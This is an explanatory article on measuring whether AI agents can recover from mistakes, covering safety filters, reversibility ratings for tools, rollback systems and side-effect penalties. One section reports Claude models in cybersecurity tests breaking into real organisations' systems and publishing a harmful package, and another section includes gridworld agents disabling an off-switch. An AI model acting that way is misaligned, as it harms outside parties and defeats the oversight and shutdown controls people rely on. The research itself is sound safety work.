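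A monitor can score high on either rate without distinguishing safe actions from unsafe ones. GPT-5 had a true-negative rate of 0.92 because it rejected almost everything, including 98% of the safe actions. Llama 3.1 had a true-positive rate of 0.95 because it approved almost everything, including 95% of the unsafe actions.

### Why a next-step monitor acts too late

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor modelled on LlamaGuard, a filter for language models. In its training data, an action was labelled unsafe only if the next state was a failure. In the five-state spaceship, such a monitor would approve the drop from state 3 to state 4.

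The driving task shows how late a next-step monitor's alarm can come. The car moves 5 m per decision and has a turning radius of 12 m. If it is heading straight for the edge of the road, it has to start turning at least 12 m away. The monitor raises no alarm until the edge is within 5 m, which is 7 m after the last point where the car could have turned in time.

A good fallback policy did not make up for the delay. Pandya and colleagues trained one by rewarding it for choosing the same actions as the benchmark. It reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but it did little to improve the agents' success rate when it took over only after an alarm from the next-step monitor. ReGuard gave the highest success rate with each of the three agents they tested.

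The next-step monitor had the lowest failure rate when it worked without a fallback, but only because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, which a real car cannot do. The success rate was no higher than without the filter, so judging by failures alone would have favoured a filter that gave no real benefit.

### A shopping cart and a back-seat driver

The second task takes place on a simulated shopping website. The cart starts over a budget of $50, and the agent has to bring the total below the budget before checkout. In the example that Pandya and colleagues describe, it can remove at most five items. Here the point of no return is easy to calculate. If k removals are left, the best possible final margin is

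50 − (cart total − sum of the k highest prices)

and the cart is doomed if this is negative. Suppose it contains five items at $15 and five at $8, for a total of $115. Removing all the $15 items would leave $40, so the best final margin is $10. If the agent first removes an $8 item, the best final margin falls to $3. If it removes a second $8 item, the margin is −$4, and the order will exceed the budget even though the agent still has three removals left. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model made this kind of mistake, removing items without allowing for the larger ones that would remain at checkout.

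ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), while three Llama models succeeded with four or five (50% to 62.5%). ReGuard's lead over the best Llama models was therefore only two carts. Pandya and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may already be able to recover in tasks that are common on the web.

In the third task, the filter can only advise the car's simulated driver, which is another language model. The benchmark filter gave ReGuard the correct steering choice, so the task tested only whether ReGuard could persuade the driver. One version of the driver had no special instructions. The other followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise deliberately chose a different action. The table shows how often the car reached the goal.

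| Advice | Ordinary driver | Driver who heeds only urgent advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 26.4% |
| From ReGuard, when its monitor saw danger | 64.2% | 41.6% |
| From the original Llama model, at every step | 82.4% | 42.9% |
| From ReGuard, at every step | 84.9% | 53.3% |

ReGuard learned to stress the danger to the driver who needed urgency, and its training made more difference with that driver. Even so, that driver failed in nearly half the runs with constant advice. Whether a car can recover from a given position on the road can therefore depend on the driver, so the state has to include how the driver responds to advice.

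Pandya and colleagues published a version of the paper in conference proceedings in July 2026. The newest general-purpose model in their comparison is still GPT-5, run at its lowest thinking setting, so the results don't show how well current models would recover. ReGuard needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and each trained filter covers only one fixed failure set.

### TAIL-Safe: correcting a robot arm

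*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) measures the margin for a particular agent rather than for the best policy. The agent is a robot arm that learned to pick up sweets by imitating 45 human demonstrations per task. It often fails if an object is slightly out of place, because small errors build up as the arm moves.

At each moment, TAIL-Safe scores three things: whether the camera can see the object, whether the scene resembles the training demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp. A small network weights these scores according to the stage of the task. Visibility matters most as the arm approaches, but less when the gripper closes, because it hides the object anyway. Subtracting a threshold gives a safety score h, which is positive when the task still looks achievable.

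A second network estimates the lowest score that will follow if the arm takes action a and then continues with its own policy π:

Q(s, a) = min { h(s, a), γ Q(s′, π(s′)) }

This is the policy's own safety value, except that the discount factor γ can shrink Q without changing its sign. The training data came from about 500 simulated runs per task, in a copy of the workspace that software built from 100 photographs. Ahmed and Begum disturbed these runs by moving objects up to 5 cm, turning them up to 30 degrees and adding noise, and about 40% of the runs failed.

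When Q falls below zero, TAIL-Safe shifts the proposed action a small step in the direction that raises Q fastest. It repeats this until Q is no longer negative, up to ten times. The real robot arm succeeded in 20% to 25% of runs without the filter and in all 50 runs of each task with it. Results were similar in simulation, with 200 runs per condition. Fifty successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%.

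The filter started fewer than one recovery per run on average, so small corrections were enough to save most of the runs that would otherwise have failed. A negative Q therefore marked states from which the arm would probably fail on its own, not points of no return. In terms of the four results above, the recovery gap is large, because the same robot in the same kind of situation could succeed far more often than its own policy did.

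Detecting unsafe states was much easier than finding a way back to safe ones. Ahmed and Begum trained an ordinary classifier that separated the two almost perfectly. But its output was nearly flat across 97.4% of the unsafe region, so it gave no direction to move in there. Following its slope led to a safe action only 6.9% of the time, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe. This comparison used TAIL-Safe's own value function to define safe actions, so the results on the real robot are better evidence that its corrections work.

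It is less clear how early the warnings come. Ahmed and Begum give the average lead time as 410 milliseconds in one place and 23 milliseconds in another. The robot acts 20 times a second, so 410 milliseconds would leave time for about eight actions to recover, and 23 milliseconds for less than half an action.

### What invalidates a test

A test can mislead if it disturbs the agent in ways the agent never meets in use. For example, a simulator can place a robot arm in a state its motors could never produce, and a crash from that state is not evidence about the arm's ordinary margin. A test can also mislead if it leaves out disturbances that do occur. TAIL-Safe's estimates become unreliable when objects move by more than 5 cm or turn by more than 30 degrees, so its perfect record applies only to workspaces where objects stay within those limits.

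The problem remains when a program invents the disturbances. Huck, Kaiser and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing*, trained a learning agent to find situations in which a mobile robot fails to avoid collisions. They found the approach effective but warned that the learned tests may lack variety. The testing agent can also exploit its reward. For example, if it is rewarded for every collision, it might learn to make a simulated pedestrian run into a stationary robot.

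A weak recovery policy, like a weak search, makes recoverable states look unrecoverable. It can also make the recovery gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 100 saved states are recoverable, but the best known policy recovers from only 80 of them and the agent from 70 of those 80. The test then wrongly counts 20 states as crossings and measures a gap of 10 states instead of 30. If Pandya and colleagues had used GPT-5 as their benchmark, ReGuard would have appeared to recover far better than the best known policy.

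The tester can reduce this error by treating a state as recoverable if anyone, including the agent, recovers from it. They can also keep the saved states and retest them when a better recovery policy becomes available. In a deterministic system, each new recovery removes a mistaken crossing, so retesting can only lower the number of crossings counted. A recovery policy can also be too strong if it relies on something that will not be available in use, as the monitor that ended the simulation did.

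### Tests that nobody could reset

Saving and restoring states works only if the saved copy includes everything the agent can affect. A simulator meets this condition if it has no connection to the outside world. If it is connected, restoring it leaves any outside effects in place, and the tester may not know about them.

This happened in cybersecurity tests of Claude, the family of language models that the company Anthropic develops. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. In three incidents, models gained access to real organisations' systems. In one, a model published a harmful software package, which ran on 15 outside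 machines in the hour or so before the repository removed it.

The testers could restore their own machines, but they could not undo what had happened on other people's. The exercise treated breaking into a target as progress, so an intrusion into a real company did not look like a failure under its rules. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises knew about the open connection until a review in July 2026, although the incidents dated back to April. Anthropic lists checks that could have helped, including testing every route to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests and examining network records afterwards.

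The first review covered about 141,000 runs but missed some that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth incident from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. In July, Anthropic had mainly blamed the faulty set-up, but the September assessment concludes that the models were also reckless and too ready to dismiss evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

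### Replaying the incidents

Anthropic studied the models' behaviour by restarting them from points in the recorded transcripts, usually with another Claude model simulating the replies of the outside systems. One model had stopped its attack after recognising the name of a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of the replays. Relying on a single run would have greatly overstated how likely the model was to stop.

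Anthropic does not know whether the model would have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. But it might never stop if the same reasoning led it to continue each time.

Giving the model a permitted way to recover made a large difference. In another set of replays, Anthropic told the model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault made the task impossible. When the replays started at the point where the model found that its practice target had shut down, it gave up within four turns every time. When they started later, with the model already considering whether the internet around it was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of replays.

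The timing of a reminder also mattered. Anthropic replayed the run of the model that had published the package, in some cases adding a reminder to leave alone any system its task did not name. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read before acting, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. It never stopped without a reminder.

These replays are less exact than restoring a simulator. The simulated replies may differ from what the real systems would have sent, and a model that reads a record of its own earlier intrusions may be more likely to continue. The replays also measure only whether the model stops. Stopping limits further damage but does not repair earlier damage, so a test of recoverability has to score stopping and repair separately.

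## Measuring recovery in software tasks

An agent that edits files, databases and accounts also has a viability kernel, but it usually has no natural failure margin. No quantity like the distance to a wall shrinks before a file is deleted. ReGuard's shopping task was an exception because prices gave it a margin in dollars. In other tasks, researchers rate actions by how hard they are to undo, count how often agents correct their own errors, or test how much more an agent can recover when software saves earlier states.

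### Reversible steps, irreversible sequence

Suppose a client will download a report at five o'clock, and failure means that the report is missing then. The agent's folder holds the report and one backup. The agent can delete the report, delete the backup, restore the report from the backup, or make a new backup from the report. If it deletes only one copy, it can undo that with one more action. If it deletes both before five o'clock, no tool can bring the report back, so the state is doomed even though the failure has not happened yet.

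The point of no return is the second deletion, regardless of which copy is deleted first. Deleting the report is therefore harmless while the other copy exists but irreversible once that copy is gone, so no fixed label for that tool can be right in both states.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can compensate for, and those that are irreversible. They list creating and deleting a file as inverses of each other, but they class deleting unique data without a backup as irreversible. They also define a reversibility ratio for a task:

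ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all available tools)

If someone rates the four tools in the example while both copies exist, all four have exact inverses and ρ = 1. According to Zhai and colleagues, an agent that has taken only such actions can adapt to any new instruction with almost no extra work. But an agent that has deleted both copies cannot obey a new instruction to keep the report.

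The order of two necessary steps can matter in the same way. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen et al., 2026) describes a task in Git, a system that records every version of a project. The agent has to remove leaked passwords from the project's history and recover colleagues' work from deleted branches. That work survives only in old versions that no branch points to, and removing the passwords requires discarding old versions. The agent must therefore put the work back on a branch before removing the passwords, or it will destroy the work permanently.

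### Rating actions by how hard they are to undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five Reversibility Classes for the tools that agents use.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, because the action has no outside effect | Act freely |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify someone |
| R2 | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited, known cost | Ask, or use an approved budget |
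| R3 | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4 | Nobody can reverse the action or make up for it | Never act without approval |

Exact restoration has three conditions:

- a version history or a saved copy records the earlier state in full
- the agent can already write that state back without anyone else's help
- nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state

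An audit log, for example, may record what the agent changed without giving it any way to undo it. A class describes what the acting agent could recover with its existing access if the tool works as intended, whether or not the agent would do so. The viability kernel is used to answer a similar question, but a class covers one action at a time.

Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for language models to call outside software. Their AI-assisted draft ratings put 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 49 in R1 and R2 together.

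Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including every tool in R1 and R2, and rated 148 of them. Of these ratings, 75 (50.7%) matched the draft, 67 were higher and 6 were lower. The number of sampled tools in R1 fell from 31 to 2. The match rate doesn't measure accuracy, because Sufi was a co-author and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. The sample also over-represents the rare classes. The differences show how much a rating depends on assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

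Even a careful reviewer may be unable to give a tool one correct rating. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it, a plain text box came back intact in Chromium and Firefox but empty in Safari. A rich-text editor came back empty in all three. Whether closing a tab is reversible thus depends on the page and the browser.

### Undoing one change without erasing another

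An undo can also reverse too much. In another experiment by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a text file, and a simulated colleague sometimes edited it afterwards. The researchers then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The results were the same for all four versions of the file they used.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved file | Restore only if the file has not changed since | Merge the versions |
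|---|---|---|---|
| No further edits | Original text returns | Original text returns | Original text returns |
| Colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | Only the agent's edit disappears |
| Colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work is lost | File stays as it is | File stays as it is |

Leaving the file alone protects the colleague's work but doesn't complete the recovery, so a person has to finish it.

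Git had similar problems. Undoing the agent's latest commit (a saved version of the project) worked if nothing had happened since. If a colleague had committed in the meantime, the same command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's, although the colleague's file stayed on disk. If the agent had committed in the middle of a merge, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress.

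The most revealing case used SQLite, a small database program. The agent created a table, the colleague added a row to it, and the undo deleted the table along with the row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a test that compares the two states would score this as a perfect recovery, even though the undo deleted the colleague's work.

Once other people have started working from the new state, the capture basin's target should be a state without the agent's mistake but with everyone else's work, rather than the old state. This target changes as they work. The experiments made changes one at a time, so they don't show what happens if a colleague saves a file during an undo.

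### Why a disclosure has no inverse

If an agent emails a list of patients to the wrong person, it can delete its own copy of the message, and the mail server may let it delete the recipient's copy too. But if the recipient has already read the list, deleting the copies doesn't undo the disclosure.

A variable in the state can represent this. It is 0 until an outsider has read the list and 1 afterwards. Sending the email can change it to 1, and no tool changes it back, because no tool acts on the reader's memory or copies. If the target requires a 0, every state with a 1 lies outside the capture basin. A backup doesn't help, because it can restore lost information but can't remove information from places the agent can't reach.

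Compensation is sometimes possible after a disclosure. If the agent discloses a password, the owner can restore security by changing it, even though the old password is no longer secret. A leaked medical record can't be made useless in this way, because nobody can change the patient's medical history.

The choice of target also explains why researchers classify the same action differently. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as something the agent can compensate for with a correction, while Waghmare and Sufi put any intended message to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete it later. A correction is enough when the goal is for a customer who was emailed the wrong price to learn the right one, but it can't help when the goal is for the recipient never to see the message.

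Disclosure often happens when an agent reads private data and later sends something out, though neither step looks dangerous alone. Waghmare and Sufi address this with a "session guard". Once the agent has read any data, the guard moves into R4 every tool that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list.

The guard was applied to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained planted malicious instructions. In 29 runs, the attack had succeeded and the action responsible could be identified. The guard would have asked for approval before that action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked 1,904 times and the simpler rule 1,895 times. The whole improvement comes from treating a request for a web page as a possible way to send data out. These figures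 don't show whether a person would have refused approval.

### Searching for an undo sequence

Instead of giving each tool a fixed class, a filter can look for a way back before each action. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, describe a filter that works from a hand-written list of how to undo each tool's effects, together with a record of the current state. Starting with the most recent action in a proposed plan, it tries to build a sequence that undoes the plan. Each undo step receives a score φ:

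- φ = w if the list contains an exact inverse, where w is the author's confidence in that entry, up to 1
- φ = w if the action is reversible under a stated condition that currently holds, and 0 if the condition does not hold
- φ = w(1 − loss) if the agent can only compensate, for example by cancelling a booking for a fee
- φ = 0 if the action uses something up for good or has an effect outside the system

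A sequence's score is its lowest φ, and POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. For example, steps that score 1, 0.99 and 0.81 give 0.81, which passes. Adding an action with an outside effect lowers the score to 0. Ten steps at 0.81 also score 0.81, but if 0.81 were the probability of undoing each step and the steps were independent, the agent would undo all ten only 12% of the time.

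POLAR could protect the report and its backup if somebody specified that deleting one copy is reversible only while the other exists. But the tested version checks conditions against the current state and doesn't fully simulate the state a plan would produce. If an agent proposed both deletions together, both might pass because each copy would still exist at the time of the check.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with six models in each. The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. It rose by 0.11 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, for four of the six airline agents, all of them fairly weak. In the shop, the score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21. POLAR blocked this model's attempts to return delivered items 150 times, although a return may be what the customer wants.

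Another result suggests that the benefit of POLAR may have come from blocking actions and not from its search for ways to undo them. In a separate airline test with the model Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues let POLAR use only exact inverses. The airline list has none, so the filter blocked nearly every change. The agent's score still rose by 0.087, about the same as the 0.080 rise with the full version.

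POLAR never carries out the undo sequences it finds, so they are only hypotheses about recovery. If it finds none, the hand-written list has no suitable entry, but the state may still be recoverable. The filter can also make a false-safe error if the list's author gives an inverse for an action but overlooks an irreversible effect of that action.

### Errors that agents correct themselves

Other researchers record what agents do after a mistake. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents ReInBench, a collection of 1,259 recorded runs in which agents browsed the web, edited documents or worked across several applications. The agents made 1,403 errors and corrected 725 of them (52%) without outside help before the run ended. Two language models labelled the errors, and three researchers checked every label.

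At step 3 of one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It noticed the problem at step 5 and reopened the airline's page at step 8. Duan and colleagues count an error as corrected when the record shows that the agent has removed the obstacle, even if it never acknowledged the mistake.

The median correction took two steps in OSWorld, a set of desktop and browser tasks, and three in the web-only tasks, although the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents corrected 54.8% of their errors in OSWorld and 32.8% in the web tasks. The agents and models differed between the two groups, and the web records had no screenshots, so the tasks themselves may not explain the difference.

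The next table covers OSWorld. The last column follows from the counts of runs and errors.

| Model | Runs | Errors | Share corrected | Uncorrected errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |

Kimi K2.5 corrected a smaller share of its errors than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors, so it left slightly fewer uncorrected per run. The share corrected also depends on which errors a model makes. An agent that learns to avoid easy mistakes may correct a smaller share of those it still makes without getting worse at recovery. Newer models may behave differently.

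After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type in the same run, but 47.5% of those of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. Selection could also explain the difference, because an agent that has corrected an error of one type has already shown it can handle that type.

When an agent corrects an error, we know that recovery was possible, but an error it leaves uncorrected may have been recoverable too. Many uncorrected errors were not fatal, since agents that corrected none of their errors still completed 20.6% of their tasks. Agents that corrected some completed 18.0%, and those that corrected all completed 60.0%. ReInBench therefore describes what particular agents did and does not show how many of the 678 uncorrected errors anyone could have repaired.

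Duan and colleagues also tried to predict, at the moment of an error, whether the agent would correct it. Their method, ReCoF, combines a language model's judgement with patterns learned from earlier runs. It identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet left uncorrected, 64% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 59% of Kimi K2.5's. About 70% of the errors it flagged did go uncorrected. The researchers did not test whether a supervisor who stepped in would have saved the task.

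### Rolling back the workspace

A rollback system gives the agent a new action, returning to an earlier state. AgentRewind, developed by Zhuang and colleagues, saves the files in the agent's working folder and the agent's context (the record of the task that the agent reads before each decision). When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a saved point and writes a note about what went wrong. The software restores the files and context, adds the note, and lets the agent continue from there.

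The main test uses MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 checks in a fixed order. After each submission, the agent learns which check it failed first. A run ends when the agent passes every check or fails the same one five times in a row. With GPT-5.4, AgentRewind raised the share of completed tasks from 62.2% to 87.8%. When Zhuang and colleagues ran the model with two other pieces of software, the gains were 23 and 16 percentage points.

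One task shows where the gain comes from. The agent had to repair a library and catalogue its test files, six of which were deliberately damaged. GPT-5.4 mini ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, which replaced the six damaged files with valid ones. Without rollback, the agent made new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Restarting from the beginning restored the originals but discarded the finished repairs, and all 26 restarts failed. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to just before the catalogue step, kept its repairs and passed every check.

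Zhuang and colleagues also collected 50 runs that had ended in failure and restarted each from its final state. The agent completed 8% of them when it simply carried on and 30% with AgentRewind. The other 70% were probably still recoverable, because every MettleBench task has a known solution from its starting state. If the saved points reach back that far, an agent could rewind to the start and follow that solution. In that case, the recovery gap between this agent and the best possible policy with the same tools is 70 percentage points.

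Removing parts of the system shows how much depends on using rollback well.

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Restores the context but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restores the files but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restores both but keeps no notes | 51.2% |

If a rollback restores only the agent's context, that context no longer matches its files. If a rollback leaves the agent without notes, the agent can forget why it went back and repeat the mistake. Both kinds of rollback did worse than no rollback.

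This is consistent with a proof in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) that allowing more restore points can never lower the best achievable chance of success. The proof covers only the best possible use of those points, and a real agent may use them badly. In the paper's tests with the model DeepSeek-V3, an earlier rollback method completed an average of 47.7% of tasks across three benchmarks, while a basic agent with no recovery method completed 62.9%.

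The system that Yu and colleagues propose reviews an agent's run at varying intervals. When it finds a problem, it returns to the latest saved point that removes the cause, while keeping lessons from the abandoned attempt. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, it completed 76.8% of tasks, compared with 69.4% when it kept no lessons and 70.5% when it kept lessons but restored nothing.

AgentRewind can't undo a network request or a change to an outside service, and neither can a tester by restoring a saved state. MettleBench also notifies the agent when its work is wrong, but in ordinary use an agent may not discover a mistake until after someone else has acted on it.

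### Proposed general measures

Some researchers want one number that applies to many tasks, but the names of these measures can mislead. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents RAIL, a method for deciding where to make extra practice attempts when training a language model. Attempts teach the model most when some succeed and others fail, so RAIL defines "recoverability" as the expected increase in the variance of the rewards, which is unrelated to undoing a mistake. If four ordinary attempts from a state would all fail and four attempts with a different setting would succeed twice, the variance rises from 0 to 0.25. A state from which every attempt already succeeds has no recoverability in this sense, although the agent always reaches its goal from there.

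Vuddanti and Chittiprolu (2026), in *Recoverability Has a Law*, are concerned with recovery itself, after failed calls to outside tools. Their measure is the Expected Recovery Regret (ERR):

ERR(π) = L(π) − L(π*)

L(π) is the expected loss of policy π. This loss adds up unresolved tool failures and the cost of each step, with later steps counting for less. L(π*) is the loss of the best possible recovery policy. ERR therefore resembles the recovery gap, except that it also counts step costs.

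Vuddanti and Chittiprolu claim that a simpler quantity predicts ERR. The Efficiency Score is

ES = RR / (1 + 0.5C)

where RR is the share of runs that succeed and C is their cost as a fraction of the highest cost observed. With the discount factor of 0.9 that they use, their law is

ERR ≈ 10(1 − ES)

A basic agent with an ES of 0.312 has a predicted regret of 6.88 and an observed regret of 7.17. The most efficient of the five strategies in the main comparison, with an ES of 0.814, has a predicted regret of 1.86 and an observed regret of 1.87.

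The close match between predicted and observed regret is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on which policy serves as the reference. Nobody knows the best possible policy, so the researchers measured observed regret against the best policy they evaluated. That policy should have a regret of zero, but the lowest regret among the five policies is 1.87, so the reference may have been a policy outside the five. A reference with a loss lower by 1 would raise every observed regret by 1 and leave the predictions unchanged. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu acknowledge that the shared reference may account for part of the match, and they have not tried a stronger one.

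ERR also can't show whether recovery is possible. Suppose a tool has stopped working permanently and no other tool can do its job. Even the best policy then fails, so an agent that wastes nothing on retries has a regret of zero, the same as an agent that recovers perfectly. The law gives the wrong regret here, because no run succeeds, which makes ES 0 and the predicted regret 10. Vuddanti and Chittiprolu restrict the law to cases where recovery attempts don't change the system permanently, which excludes the deleted report and most other points of no return.

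The Viability Index takes its name from Aubin's theory. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, quote his definition of the viability kernel and propose the index as part of their Agent Viability Framework. It combines three margins: how far the agent's behaviour has drifted from its usual pattern, how unequally it treats different groups of people, and how stable the monitoring system is. Each margin is the unused part of a limit, so a drift of 0.02 under a limit of 0.10 gives 0.8. The index is a weighted average:

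VI = 0.5 × drift margin + 0.3 × fairness margin + 0.2 × stability margin

These are current margins, like the braking car's distance to the wall, so unlike the safety value, they can look safe even when failure is already unavoidable.

Averaging can also hide a broken limit. In a worked example by Marín and Chaudhary, an agent that screens loan applications gradually blocks more people from a minority group. After 500 decisions, the fairness margin is −0.04, so the agent has already broken that limit, but the index is still 0.634 because the other margins are 0.96 and 0.83.

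The framework also predicts when the index will reach zero by extending its recent trend in a straight line. After 300 decisions, the forecast is that the agent has 1,219 left, but the agent breaks the fairness limit after about 181 more. Marín and Chaudhary call the forecast conservative, but here it would warn too late, which is the dangerous kind of error. Their system also checks each limit separately, which catches the breach. All the numbers in the example are assumptions, and Marín and Chaudhary leave a quantitative evaluation to later work.

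They prove that their version of the viability kernel is never empty, but only because they let the system stop the agent at any time and count every stopped state as viable. An agent that deleted both copies of the report and then stopped would pass this test, even though the client would have no report at five o'clock.

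## Open-ended settings

Deleting both copies of the report counts as a failure only because someone said beforehand that the client needs the report. An agent with access to a whole organisation can change thousands of files and accounts, and nobody can list every state that someone will later regret. Some permanent mistakes look harmless until someone makes them. The agent's tools may also change while it works, and people react to what it does.

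### Counting lost options

Without a list of failures, a tester can still measure how many options an action removes. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[ γᴺ ]

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor. With γ = 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever arriving. Relative reachability is the average loss of R in the current state s, compared with a baseline state s′:

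d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states y of max{ R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 }

where |S| is the number of states. The agent's training reward is its task reward minus a multiple of d, but a tester could also compute d for an agent trained in some other way.

Suppose a robot can stand in five places in a room with two vases, each intact or broken. That makes 20 states. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes 10 of them unreachable, so d = 0.5, and breaking both makes 15 unreachable, so d = 0.75. A simpler measure, which checks only whether the robot can restore the baseline state, gives the maximum penalty in both cases, so a robot that has to break one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

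Relative reachability distinguishes the two cases, but its value does not grow in proportion to the damage. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives d = 1 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the tenth broken vase adds less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but people would then have to do part of the work of listing what matters again.

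### What the agent is compared with

The result also depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- **Starting state:** the state in which the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the state the world would now be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

The baselines were tested in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with the starting-state baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the customer would have eaten the sushi if the agent had done nothing.

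In another gridworld, a vase on a conveyor belt breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward for taking it off. The inaction baseline counts the intact vase as a deviation, because the vase would have broken without the agent. With this baseline and γ = 0.99, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The stepwise baseline avoided both problems.

However, doing nothing isn't always harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where the default outcome is a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, in the earlier example of the braking car, if doing nothing means keeping the speed constant, the agent can drive into the wall without penalty. These measures cover only the damage that an agent adds to the default outcome, while the safety value covers failure from any cause.

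### Preserving the ability to pursue other goals

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure changes in what the agent could achieve instead of which states it could reach. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that the agent isn't actually pursuing. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the highest total discounted reward for goal i that the agent could still collect after taking action a, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. Then

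penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

and the agent's reward is

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / (sum over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅))

where R is the task reward and λ sets the level of caution. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, worth 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing but 3 and 5 after some action. The penalty is 3 + 1 = 4 and the divisor is 10. With λ = 0.67, a task reward of 1 falls to 0.73.

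Surprisingly, the auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 randomly generated reward functions, but in one gridworld five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner. Most goals are easier to pursue when the crate can still move, so preserving the agent's ability to pursue a few random goals also preserves its ability to pursue others that nobody specified.

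The table shows which versions passed five tests. The agent had to avoid trapping the crate, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase and then putting it back in danger, or stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

| Version | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
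| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalising only losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model of the future | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalized gains as well as losses. The comparison is therefore more informative about these two design choices than about the difference between states and goals.

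The version without a model failed the off-switch test because disabling the switch has a delayed effect. The agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so waiting loses it very little. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point per step for staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, staying on is worth 250 and waiting one step is worth 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though the agent has avoided a shutdown that would have lost it 250. Full AUP instead simulates several steps of doing nothing after each option and compares the results.

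### Later problems and repairs

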